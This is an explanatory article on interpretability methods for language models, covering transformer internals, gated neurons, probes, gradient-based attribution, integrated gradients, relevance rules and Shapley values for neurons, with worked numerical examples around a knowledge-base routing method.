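# Tracing intent recognition in language models with gradients and Shapley values

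## What neurons, intents and attribution scores are

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Developers train it on a large amount of writing and then on examples of good replies so that it can answer questions. The same question can call for a textbook explanation or a clinical guideline, depending on who is asking and why. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, want to know which parts carry information about what the user wants.

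One way to look for those parts starts from gradients, which are also used to train the network. The method scores each part using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. *DFAMS* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to choose which of several knowledge bases (document collections that a model can search) should supply the material for an answer.

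### One query on its way through a transformer

Yang and colleagues illustrate their idea with the query "Can hypertensive patients use ibuprofen?", which can also illustrate how the network operates. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to find and change the working parts of a language model, describes the standard design.

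A program first cuts the query into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("hypertensive" might become two or three of them). Each token has its own vector, a long list of numbers, in a table that the model learned in training. That vector is the starting state of the token's residual stream: the running vector that every layer takes as input and adds to. A layer makes two additions. If $x$ is the residual stream on entry, then

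$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

Attention moves information between tokens. At the question mark, for instance, it compares the vector there with the vectors of the earlier tokens, gives each token a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the question mark's vector. This is how the vector at the end of the query can contain information about both high blood pressure and ibuprofen. The feed-forward layer (the "FFN" above, which many papers call an MLP) contains the neurons and transforms the vector at each position separately.

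After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. The model outputs a token, perhaps "Generally", appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

Each layer only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers contributed. It is therefore reasonable to ask how much one part contributed, but the answer isn't easy to find because what a later layer adds depends on what the earlier layers added.

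### The neuron, plain and gated

In its simplest form the feed-forward layer has two matrices with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them:

$$s = \sigma(x W_{\text{in}}), \qquad \text{FFN}(x) = s\, W_{\text{out}}.$$

The middle vector $s$ is longer than $x$ (four times as long in Yang and colleagues' version). Each entry $s_j$ is the activation of one neuron, a single number per token. Neuron $j$ has one column of $W_{\text{in}}$ and one row of $W_{\text{out}}$. The column is a direction in the residual stream, and the activation depends on how far the current vector points in that direction. The neuron multiplies its row by the activation and adds the result to the stream. For example, a neuron whose column is associated with drug names might have an activation of 0 at "Can" and 4 at "ibuprofen", where the layer would add four times the neuron's row to the stream.

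The Qwen and Llama models, on which much of the work in this area runs, have a more complicated layer. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) traces it to gated units that Dauphin and colleagues introduced in 2017 and Shazeer adapted to transformers in 2020; the variant called SwiGLU is now standard in open models. In the notation of *Prox* (2026), a gated layer has three matrices:

$$u = xW_{\text{up}}, \qquad h = \text{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}), \qquad s = u \odot h, \qquad \text{FFN}(x) = sW_{\text{down}}.$$

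The up projection and the gate projection each produce one number per neuron. The layer multiplies the two numbers, and the down projection maps the product back to the residual stream. SiLU, also called Swish, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, turns large negative ones into nearly zero, and dips slightly below zero in between.

A gated neuron has two input directions and one output direction. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that strong activations can therefore have either sign, which matters for any method that ranks neurons by activation. Suppose the gate projection gives 3 and the up projection gives −2. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, the product is about −5.7, and the layer subtracts 5.7 times the output vector. If the gate projection gives −6 instead, SiLU returns about −0.015 and the neuron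 contributes almost nothing, however large the up value is. The paper also reports many neurons whose two input directions are nearly at right angles and yet seem to represent the same concept, as a sort of double check before the neuron fires.

A neuron's "activation" can refer to different numbers. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, use the output after the nonlinearity, which in a gated layer is the product of gate and up. This is the sensible choice because the product multiplies the output vector. (They also defend single neurons as units worth studying, which others dispute.) Yang and colleagues define a neuron by the two-matrix formula, although the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in their experiments have gated layers, and they measure only the output of the up projection. An up value can be large when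 the gate value is near zero, so although it may still be informative about the query, it doesn't measure what the neuron passed on to the rest of the network.

### Intent, and what stands in for it

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) defines a user's intent as the communicative goal behind a request. By its definition, a model understands intent if prompts with the same intent produce identical distributions of responses and prompts with different intents produce distinct ones. "Is ibuprofen all right with high blood pressure?" should produce the same distribution of responses as the original query, provided the person wants the same thing. This standard is demanding, and it covers only the model's behaviour, not its neurons.

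Looking inside the model requires examples with known answers, and nobody can observe directly what a user wanted. Experimenters therefore pick something they can label and let it stand for the intent. The choice varies a lot between studies:

- The type of task. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.
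- The type of user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), the labels are the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, in synthetic conversations.
- The knowledge base that should answer. This is the label in DFAMS. Its medical queries belong to PubMed (a database of research papers), StatPearls (a clinical reference), medical textbooks or medical Wikipedia, and its general queries to one of ten clusters of Wikipedia passages, such as music or sport.

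None of these is quite intent. A question about which album a band released in 2021 belongs to the music cluster because of its topic, so a neuron that tracked topics could sort it. Choosing between a textbook and a database of research papers is closer to a question of purpose. The label in *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) is closer still, because it records whether someone who shares a thing they made, such as a birdhouse, wants recognition or a critique.

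Yang and colleagues use the ibuprofen query to illustrate how the purpose behind a question could affect a model. In their example, a student who asks it wants the basic pharmacology of how ibuprofen's class of painkillers affects blood pressure, which course materials would cover. A doctor who asks it wants clinical studies and guidelines on safety in hypertensive patients. In the figure's caption and the introduction, they hypothesize that the model recognizes which of the two is asking, and that different neurons become active in each case, with their activity pointing to different sources. Their experiments label queries by knowledge base, not by who is asking, so they don't test the contrast between student and doctor.

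A transformer computes identical activations from identical tokens, apart from rounding differences in the hardware. If the five words are the entire input, every neuron therefore has the same activation for the student's query as for the doctor's, and no method can find a neuron that distinguishes them. The activations can differ only if the rest of the prompt differs, for example if an earlier message mentions an exam or a patient.

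Given such context, something like the hypothesised distinction is at least plausible. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports experiments on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B with an "expertise" vector, a direction in the model's internal state (the residual stream). Adding the vector at a middle layer raised the reading level of the answers, and subtracting it lowered it. But these experiments tested how a direction affects the difficulty of the prose, so they give little evidence about which individual neurons are involved or which documents a model would need.

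### Responding, carrying and mattering

A neuron may be strongly active on queries about drug safety without the model using it to recognise such queries. Establishing what the neuron responds to, what an observer can read from it, and what the model's answer depends on requires a different kind of evidence in each case.

To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers run many texts through the model and inspect the neuron's activations. Zhang and colleagues describe a study that averaged each neuron's activation over texts in two contrasting styles, such as positive and negative, and selected the neurons that were much more active on one style. This method takes little compute and needs no extra training. But an active neuron may have no effect on the output, because a later layer may cancel what it added.

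A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as "wants recognition", from the activations of a model whose weights stay fixed. Kwon's experiment shows that a probe can detect an intent that the model often doesn't act on. Each pair of messages ended in the same words, and only a preceding clause set the intent. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on an eighth, repeating this for each phrasing in turn. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the probe was right every time at its best layer, while a classifier given only the words scored 0.48, about chance. Yet when the sender wanted recognition, the model's default reply matched that intent only 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Three of the six models Kwon tested showed such a gap, while the other three mostly acted on the intent they represented.

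A high probe score may also reflect only the wording of the input. This seems more worrying for labels like a knowledge base, since the word "album" in a query gives away a music label. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, revisited the probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status and trained a plain text classifier on the same conversations. The classifier reached accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98, and the published probes' scores of 0.94 to 0.98 were within its margin of error. Garg does not conclude that the model has no representation of its user. The role-played conversations had been written to reveal the attribute, so the scores can't show whether the model has one.

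Researchers have to intervene in a model to find out what its answer depends on. In an ablation, they replace a neuron's activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and see how the output changes. This is the most direct evidence available, but each ablation requires another run of the model, and a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. As a shortcut, attribution scores estimate, for all neurons at once, how much of an output or an error each one accounts for.

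The estimate usually starts from a loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. If the right answer to "which knowledge base?" is PubMed and the model gives it a probability of 0.25, the usual loss is $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$; at a probability of 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when one activation changes slightly. A gradient of −0.2 means that raising the activation by 0.1 would lower the loss by about 0.02. These scores take little compute because one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every neuron. But they predict the effects of small changes, so they can be inaccurate for switching a neuron off, which is often a large change.

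Attribution scores only predict which neurons matter, so researchers score neurons first and then ablate them to test the prediction. Han and colleagues built pairs of nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and scored each neuron by its difference in activation between the two, multiplied by a gradient. They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and replaced their activations with those from the altered problem. Accuracy on other tasks in the same domain fell by 25.9% on average, compared with 2.5% for tasks in different domains.

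*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) offers partial evidence, from arithmetic, of how many of the right neurons such scores find. Feucht and colleagues had already identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B by a more laborious method. The 40 neurons with the highest gradient scores included 14 of the 15 known neurons for questions about weekdays, but only 17 of the 28 for plain addition. That is good enough for listing candidates, but a neuron's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. The paper treats gradient scoring as a first step before causal tests.

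### Where "dynamic information flow" comes from

Researchers were describing language models in terms of information flow well before DFAMS, as in *Information Flow Routes* (2024). *Maintaining Informative Coherence* (2024) reviews several such studies, including work on how attention passes information from token to token and how label words in a prompt gather information from the examples around them. In *DFAMS*, the first version of the paper, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) already used the capitalised phrase "Dynamic Information Flow" (DIF), which they defined as "a latent path through which information propagates dynamically across transformer layers". They credit the idea to earlier research on arithmetic, factual recall and attention heads, but the extension to user intent is their own.

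In practice, DIF is a list of the activations, on a given query, of the neurons that the scores selected. It doesn't include the connections between neurons that a path would have, so the name implies a little more than the method extracts.

Yang and colleagues write a small probing set of labelled queries, each inside a prompt that lists the knowledge bases and asks which one fits. They compute the loss on the model's answer and the gradients of that loss, then use these to estimate each neuron's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the neurons could be added to the network. They keep the highest-scoring groups of neurons in a couple of layers. For a new query, they record those neurons' activations as one long vector, and a small separate network uses the vector to choose a knowledge base.

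## What a gradient says about a neuron

Suppose the ibuprofen query is labelled PubMed. The prompt lists four knowledge bases, and the model gives PubMed a probability of 0.25, StatPearls 0.40, the textbooks 0.25 and medical Wikipedia 0.10. A real model also spreads some probability over the rest of its vocabulary, but that doesn't matter here. The loss on the label is 1.39, as in the earlier example. The backward pass calculates the gradients of this loss, starting at the output and working back one layer at a time.

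### The backward pass on one query

Before the model has probabilities it has raw scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. If $z_k$ is the logit of answer $k$ and $p_k$ its probability, the derivative of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled answer and 0 for the others. For the ibuprofen query this gives −0.75 for PubMed, 0.40 for StatPearls, 0.25 for the textbooks and 0.10 for Wikipedia. Raising PubMed's logit would lower the loss. Raising any of the others would increase it, StatPearls most of all because it is the strongest rival.

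Each logit is the dot product of the final residual stream vector with a fixed vector $t_k$ for that answer, if we ignore a normalization step. The gradient with respect to the residual stream is therefore $\delta = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\, t_k$. A neuron in the last layer adds its output row $w$, multiplied by its activation $a$, to the stream, so its gradient is

$$g = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = w \cdot \delta.$$

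A negative $g$ means that, on balance, the neuron's row points towards PubMed and away from its rivals. The same formula holds for earlier layers, but $\delta$ then combines a part that comes straight back along the residual stream with parts that come back through the attention and feed-forward layers above. A neuron active at the token "ibuprofen" can affect an answer several tokens later only through attention, and the backward pass follows that route in reverse.

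Computing the gradients gives one value per neuron per token and takes roughly twice the compute of one forward pass. Getting a single number per neuron requires either summing these values across tokens or using the value at one token.

### From a slope to the effect of removal

The simplest way to estimate the effect of removing a neuron is to assume that the gradient, which is the slope of the loss, stays the same all the way down to zero. Removal changes the activation by $-a$, so

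$$L(\text{neuron removed}) - L \approx -g \cdot a.$$

With an activation of 4 and a gradient of −0.2, setting the neuron to zero would raise the loss by an estimated 0.8, from 1.39 to 2.19, and PubMed's probability would drop from 0.25 to about 0.11. A positive product $g \cdot a$ means that the model should do slightly better on this query without the neuron. If the ablation replaces the activation with some other value $a'$ instead of zero, the estimated change in loss is $-g\,(a - a')$. When a higher output is better, as with a logit, a positive product means that the neuron helps, and $g \cdot a$ is the estimated drop in the output when the neuron is set to zero.

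Multiplying the gradient by the activation fixes two faults of the raw gradient. First, a neuron with an activation of zero can have a large gradient, so it ranks high even though removing it does nothing. Second, the raw gradient depends on arbitrary choices of scale. Halving the weights going into a plain up projection and doubling the neuron's output row would leave the network's function unchanged but double the neuron's gradient. The activation would halve, so the product would stay the same.

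The product also settles part of a worry about gated neurons. The neuron's activation is $s = u \cdot h$, the up value times the gate value, and DFAMS measures only $u$. By the chain rule,

$$u \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = u \cdot h \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = s \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial s},$$

so gradient times activation comes out the same whichever number one uses. This makes sense, since setting $u$ to zero switches the whole neuron off. The choice does matter for raw gradients, and for recording activations on new queries.

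### Integrated gradients and conductance

The slope at one point can miss a neuron's contribution entirely. Suppose two neurons feed an output that cannot exceed 1:

$$F(a_1, a_2) = \min(1,\ a_1 + a_2), \qquad a_1 = a_2 = 1.$$

The sum is 2, well above the cap, so a small change in either activation doesn't affect the output. Both gradients are therefore zero, and so is gradient times activation. These scores correctly predict that removing one neuron has no effect, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1. But they don't show that removing both takes the output from 1 to 0.

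Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the slope along a path instead of taking it at the end. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline $a'$, often all zeros, to the actual activations $a$:

$$\text{IG}_j = (a_j - a'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(a' + \alpha (a - a')\big)}{\partial a_j}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, both activations equal $\alpha$ on the way up, so their sum is $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 until the sum reaches the cap at $\alpha = 0.5$, and 0 after that. Each neuron therefore gets 0.5. The two shares add up to 1, the full difference between the baseline output and the actual output. This property, called completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general.

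The answer depends on both neurons changing together. If only $a_1$ goes from 0 to 1 while $a_2$ stays at 1, the sum goes from 1 to 2, the slope is zero throughout, and the first neuron gets an attribution of zero. Integrating over one neuron alone gives the exact effect of removing it. So software that scales one layer at a time would give 0.5 each to two such neurons in the same layer, but zero to both if they were in different layers and neither influenced the other.

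In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over several points, and each point needs its own backward pass. Ten evenly spaced points give 0.4 or 0.5 in this example, depending on how the software treats the corner at exactly 1. A single point at the far end gives 0, the same as gradient times activation.

There is also some choice about what to move along the path. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, sort out several versions that other papers tend to blur. The version above treats the neurons as if they were the network's inputs. Conductance, from a 2019 paper by Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, moves the actual input (the token vectors) from a baseline $x'$ to $x$ and lets each neuron's activation $a$ change as it naturally would:

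$$\text{Cond}_a = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\, \frac{d a}{d \alpha}\, d\alpha \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(x^{(i)})}{\partial a}\,\Big(a(x^{(i)}) - a(x^{(i-1)})\Big).$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th of $n$ points on the path. Conductance credits a neuron for the slope at the points where the neuron is changing. A popular variant, which Arora and colleagues call IG-inputs, averages the slope over the whole path and then multiplies by the neuron's total change. The two can differ a lot. Suppose a neuron rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where the slope is 2, and stays at 1 in the second half, where the slope is 0. Conductance gives it 2, but IG-inputs gives it 1, because half of its average comes from the stretch where the neuron wasn't changing. Arora and colleagues consider conductance the most principled version, but recent benchmarks don't use it.

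All of this assumes a differentiable output. When a model chooses a knowledge base, it gives a single answer, so a loss on that answer is enough. For long chains of reasoning, where only the final result is right or wrong, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, use a technique from reinforcement learning. They take the gradient of the log-probability of every generated token, weight it by how much better or worse than expected the outcome was, and integrate along a path from a baseline. They integrate for the usual reason, that raw gradients are noisy and capture only local sensitivity.

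### Relevance rules

Another family of methods needs only one backward pass but changes the rules for it. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. For a linear layer $z = Wx$, the rule in LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*, the documentation of a software library for these methods, is

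$$R_i = x_i \sum_j W_{ji}\, \frac{R_j}{z_j + \varepsilon}.$$

Each input gets a share of $R_j$ in proportion to what it added to $z_j$, and the small $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. At a nonlinear function with one input, such as SiLU, the relevance passes through unchanged. If we apply these two rules to $\min(1, a_1 + a_2)$, the output's relevance of 1 passes through the cap to the sum. Each neuron supplied half of the sum, so each gets 0.5, the same as with integrated gradients but without integrating along a path.

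Passing relevance unchanged through SiLU amounts to replacing its slope with the ratio of its output to its input, which can be very different. SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at an input near −1.28. The slope there is zero, so an ordinary gradient passes no credit back through the gate, even though the gate's output is nonzero. The ratio is about 0.22, so using it passes some credit back.

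Arora and colleagues apply a recent method of this kind, RelP, to single neurons. RelP runs the forward pass as normal, but in the backward pass it treats the normalization divisor, SiLU's ratio, and the attention weights as constants. It then multiplies the resulting gradient by the activation, or by the activation's difference from a baseline.

Gated layers need one more correction because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. The neuron from the previous section has a gate projection of 3 and an up value of −2, and their product after applying SiLU to the gate is about −5.7. With SiLU's ratio held constant, input times gradient assigns −5.7 to the gate side and another −5.7 to the up side, so the attributions sum to twice the neuron's value. The error doubles with each gated layer, so a path through ten of them would be counted 1,024 times. RelP's "half rule" halves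 the gradient at each such multiplication, and Arora and colleagues prove that this restores completeness.

With the attention weights held constant, however, a neuron gets no credit if it helps by changing which earlier token the model attends to. This omission could be important for a query whose meaning depends on an earlier mention of a patient or an exam. The rules also don't carry over to every model. LXT lists its support for Qwen 3 as experimental because the scores are skewed towards the first token.

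### How the rules compare in tests

Arora and colleagues compared several rules for scoring the connections between parts of a model. They used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) with Llama 3.1 on five tasks: identifying who receives an object in a sentence, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, easy science questions, and hard science questions. The test keeps only the top-scoring share of connections and replaces the signals on the rest with those from a contrasting input. It then measures how far the reduced model's behaviour is from the full model's, averaged over all the shares one could keep. A perfect result is zero, and scoring the connections at random gives 0.74.

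The plain gradient times the difference in activation averaged 0.08, as did RelP. Integrating the gradients was slightly worse, averaging 0.10 for IG-inputs and 0.16 for the version that moves the activations. On the hard science questions, the figures were 0.15 for RelP, 0.18 for the plain gradient, and 0.22 and 0.37 for the two integrated versions. Scoring whole parts instead of the connections between them made a bigger difference, with averages of 0.45 for plain gradients and 0.41 for integrated ones.

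The test compares attention heads and entire feed-forward layers, so it doesn't show which rule ranks single neurons best. In the paper's own neuron-level tests on subject–verb agreement, RelP beat integrated gradients. But the test does suggest that the theoretical advantages of integration may not justify ten or more backward passes.

Gradient times activation did much worse in a test that switched off thousands of neurons at once. Song, Yin and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, presented at MLSys 2026, wanted to save compute by running only the neurons that matter for the current token. They scored every neuron and attention head by its effect on the log-probability of the next token, kept the highest-scoring fraction in each layer, and had the model answer the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The measure is BLEU, which counts overlapping word sequences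 between the model's answer and a reference answer. With half of the neurons and heads active, the results were:

| Score used for ranking | Phi-2 | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 5.3 | 0.61 | 1.39 |
| Gradient × activation | 22.5 | 0.96 | 4.2 |
| Absolute value of gradient × activation | 23.7 | 3.06 | 10.08 |
| Size of activation alone | 25.3 | 6.95 | 13.58 |
| Corrected gradient × activation | 29.6 | 8.04 | 24.48 |
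| Everything active | 33.9 | 10.72 | 26.52 |

Multiplying the gradient by the activation helped in every model, as the argument about scale would suggest. Ranking neurons by the size of the activation alone did better still, by a factor of three on Llama-3-8B. The sign of the gradient-based score may be part of the reason. Gradient times activation first discards the neurons with the most negative scores, on the assumption that removing them improves the model. If those estimates are wrong, the method removes highly active neurons by mistake. Taking the absolute value keeps these neurons from being discarded first, and it more than doubled the BLEU score on Llama-3-8B.

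Song and colleagues' own explanation is that the scores go out of date. The backward pass calculates all of them with every neuron running. Once neurons in one layer are off, the activations in later layers change, and so do the gradients there. Let $i$ be a neuron in an earlier layer. Song and colleagues define the error from removing it in terms of a later layer: take the neurons that the old ranking would switch off and add up their new scores, then subtract the total for the neurons that a fresh ranking would switch off. They derive a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of

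$$|a_i| \sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k}\right)^2},$$

where the sum runs over all neurons in neuron $i$'s layer. On Phi-2 the error averaged a little under half of the bound, so they add half of the bound to each neuron's score. This is the "corrected" row in the table. The correction also helped on Qwen2.5-7B, from one of the model families in the DFAMS experiments. In a task with three possible answers and 70% of the neurons active, accuracy was 0.32 with gradient times activation, which is about chance, and 0.55 with the correction. The full model scored 0.77.

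The gains are large, but the derivation behind them is shaky. According to one step, the scores in an earlier layer add up to the same total as those in a later layer. The proof works only if the output of the layers in between always equals their slope times their input, as in a linear map without a constant term. Gated layers don't behave this way, which is why Arora and colleagues' half rule exists.

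The square root is the same for every neuron in a layer, so the correction ranks those neurons by the size of their activation. If the roughly 14,000 neurons in a Llama layer had gradients of similar size, the correction would be about sixty times as large as the original score, and the corrected ranking would be nearly the same as ranking by activation size alone. The corrected ranking did far better than ranking by activation size, so either a few neurons have most of the gradient or some of the gain has another source. It seems best to treat the correction as a heuristic that worked in these tests.

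A third set of measurements comes from a method designed for gated models. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, in *Dual Path Attribution*, presented it at ICML 2026; a newer version of the paper, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), renames it. The method starts from the vector $t$ that raises the logit of the target answer and carries it backwards, adjusting it at each layer. A gated neuron contributes $u \cdot h \cdot (w_{\text{down}} \cdot t)$ to the logit. With $\lambda = w_{\text{down}} \cdot t$ and $z$ for the gate projection, the neuron sends back

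$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, h\, \lambda\, w_{\text{up}} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \frac{h}{z}\, u\, \lambda\, w_{\text{gate}}.$$

The first term holds the gate constant, and the second holds the up value constant. The method's original name refers to these two paths, and the halves serve the same purpose as RelP's half rule. Unlike RelP, the method also sends credit back through the calculation of the attention weights, so a neuron that redirects attention can get a score.

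Jantsch and colleagues ranked all the attention heads and neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For a range of cutoffs, they measured the probability of the right answer when only the top-ranked parts were left, and subtracted the probability when those parts were missing. On a set of factual statements, the raw gradient scored 27, gradient times activation 81 and their method 124. Scores can exceed 100 because some parts lower the probability of the right answer. On the task of working out who receives an object, the scores were 31, 84 and 87, so their method was only slightly ahead of gradient times activation. Ranking only the attention heads, by activation, scored 93 on that task. Because the test mixes heads with neurons, it's hard to say how much of the improvement concerns neurons.

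They also checked their scores against exact interventions on 1,024 attention heads. The two lists of the top 20 heads overlapped by 70%, but the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise. They report no such check for neurons.

### What the gradient leaves out

The estimate $-g \cdot a$ is the first term of a series whose second term is $\tfrac{1}{2} c\, a^2$, where $c$ is the rate at which the gradient changes. For the neuron with an activation of 4 and a gradient of −0.2, a modest $c$ of 0.1 would add 0.8 to the estimate and double it. Because the second term grows with the square of the activation, the estimate tends to be least reliable for the most active neurons, which are often at the top of the list.

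Saturation hides neurons that matter, both at the output and inside the network. If the model gave PubMed a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.25, the derivative of the loss with respect to PubMed's logit would be −0.01 instead of −0.75. The derivatives for the rival logits would shrink too, since they always add up to the same amount with the opposite sign. Gradients throughout the model are computed from these derivatives, so they would also be far smaller. In a set of labelled queries, the ones the model recognizes most confidently would then add the least to an average score. Jantsch and colleagues avoid this by starting from the logit, but their method misses neurons that help PubMed only by suppressing StatPearls, because those neurons have no effect on PubMed's logit, whereas a loss on the label does count them.

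Compensation has the opposite effect and makes a neuron look more important than it is. Suppose a later neuron is silent as long as an earlier one is active, and takes over when it isn't:

$$F = a + \max(0,\ 1 - a), \qquad a = 2.$$

The output is 2 and the slope is 1, so the predicted drop from removing the first neuron is 2. When it is removed, the later neuron switches on and the output falls only to 1. The backward pass includes later layers' responses only to a tiny change, which is too small to switch on the later neuron.

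Integrated gradients gets this case right because the path from 0 to 2 passes through the region where the backup is active. But no rule that gives each neuron one number can describe every removal. In the $\min(1, a_1 + a_2)$ example, giving each neuron 0.5 divides the output fairly and correctly predicts the effect of removing both neurons, but removing either one alone doesn't change the output.

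## Shapley values for neurons and what they cost to compute

Integrated gradients assigned 0.5 to each of the two neurons in $\min(1, a_1 + a_2)$. We can get the same figure without gradients by starting with both neurons off and switching them on one at a time. The first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each neuron comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its average contribution is 0.5. This average is the neuron's Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley, who introduced the idea in 1953.

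### The formula and its axioms

In game theory, a coalition is any subset of the players, and a function $v$ gives its worth. Here the players are $n$ neurons, which form the set $N$, and a coalition $S$ is the set of neurons left on. To find $v(S)$, researchers remove all the other neurons, run the network on some test inputs and measure how well it does. They don't retrain it. The Shapley value of neuron $i$ is

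$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the gain in performance when neuron $i$ joins the coalition $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all $n!$ orders in which the members of $S$, and no other neurons, come before $i$. With three neurons, the fraction is 1/3 when $i$ joins an empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions with one member, and 1/3 when $i$ joins both of the others. Every coalition size has the same total weight, here 1/3.

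Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used this formula to score parts of image classifiers. They chose it because it is the only formula with certain properties, which game theorists usually state as four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference in performance between the full network and the network with every neuron removed.
- Symmetry: two neurons that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
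- Null player: a neuron that never changes performance, whatever else is on, gets zero. A neuron whose output row is all zeros is an example.
- Additivity: if worth is the sum of two measures, a neuron's value is the sum of its values on each. It follows that a neuron's value for average performance on a hundred queries is the average of its values on the individual queries. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that hospitals which can't share patient data could each score the neurons on their own cases and pool the results.

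Ghorbani and Zou write the total in the efficiency axiom as $v(N)$, which is correct only if a network with every neuron turned off scores zero. That's nearly true for a classifier with 1,000 classes. But a model choosing among four knowledge bases would score about 0.25 by guessing, so the score with every neuron off has to be subtracted from $v(N)$.

The proof that only one formula satisfies the axioms also helps explain the values. It breaks the game into simple games, one for each set of neurons, in which the set produces a fixed gain or loss only when all its members are on. Neurons outside the set get zero because they contribute nothing, and those inside get equal shares because they are interchangeable. By additivity, a neuron's value is the sum of its shares across the simple games.

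### An example with three neurons

Suppose that three neurons affect the probability that a model gives to the right knowledge base, and that worth is this probability:

| Neurons left on | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The neurons can be switched on in six orders. For instance, in the order B, C, A, B raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, C raises it to 0.7, and A raises it to 0.8.

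| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The three values add up to 0.6, the total gain from 0.2 to 0.8.

A and B overlap. Each adds 0.3 by itself, but together they add only 0.4, which is 0.2 less than the sum. In the proof's terms, the pair has a simple game worth −0.2, and each neuron gets half of that. C depends on B. It adds nothing by itself or with only A on, but it adds 0.2 once B is on. So B and C have a simple game worth +0.2, which is also split equally. The remaining simple games, for A with C and for all three together, are worth zero. So A gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, B gets 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, and C gets 0 + 0.1 = 0.1.

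Removing one neuron at a time from the full network gives a different ranking. The probability falls by 0.1 without A, 0.3 without B and 0.2 without C, so C ranks above A. The Shapley value ranks A above C because A helps a lot in coalitions that lack B. Single removals are the better choice for finding the neuron whose loss would most harm the intact model. Zheng and Raskutti (2026) point out in *MinShap* that a neuron can have a positive Shapley value even when removing it from the full network does no harm.

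When neurons interact only in pairs, as they do here, a neuron's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins last. For A, this is (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2.

### Two choices the axioms leave open

The axioms don't determine which number should replace a removed neuron's activation. Suppose B has an activation of about 4 on every query. Replacing it with zero could change the output a lot. Replacing it with its average would change almost nothing, so B would become a null player with a value of zero. If A and C have average activations of zero, they are removed the same way under both methods, and using averages makes every coalition behave as if B were on. The total gain shrinks to 0.3, of which A gets 0.1 and C gets 0.2, so C goes from the lowest value to the highest.

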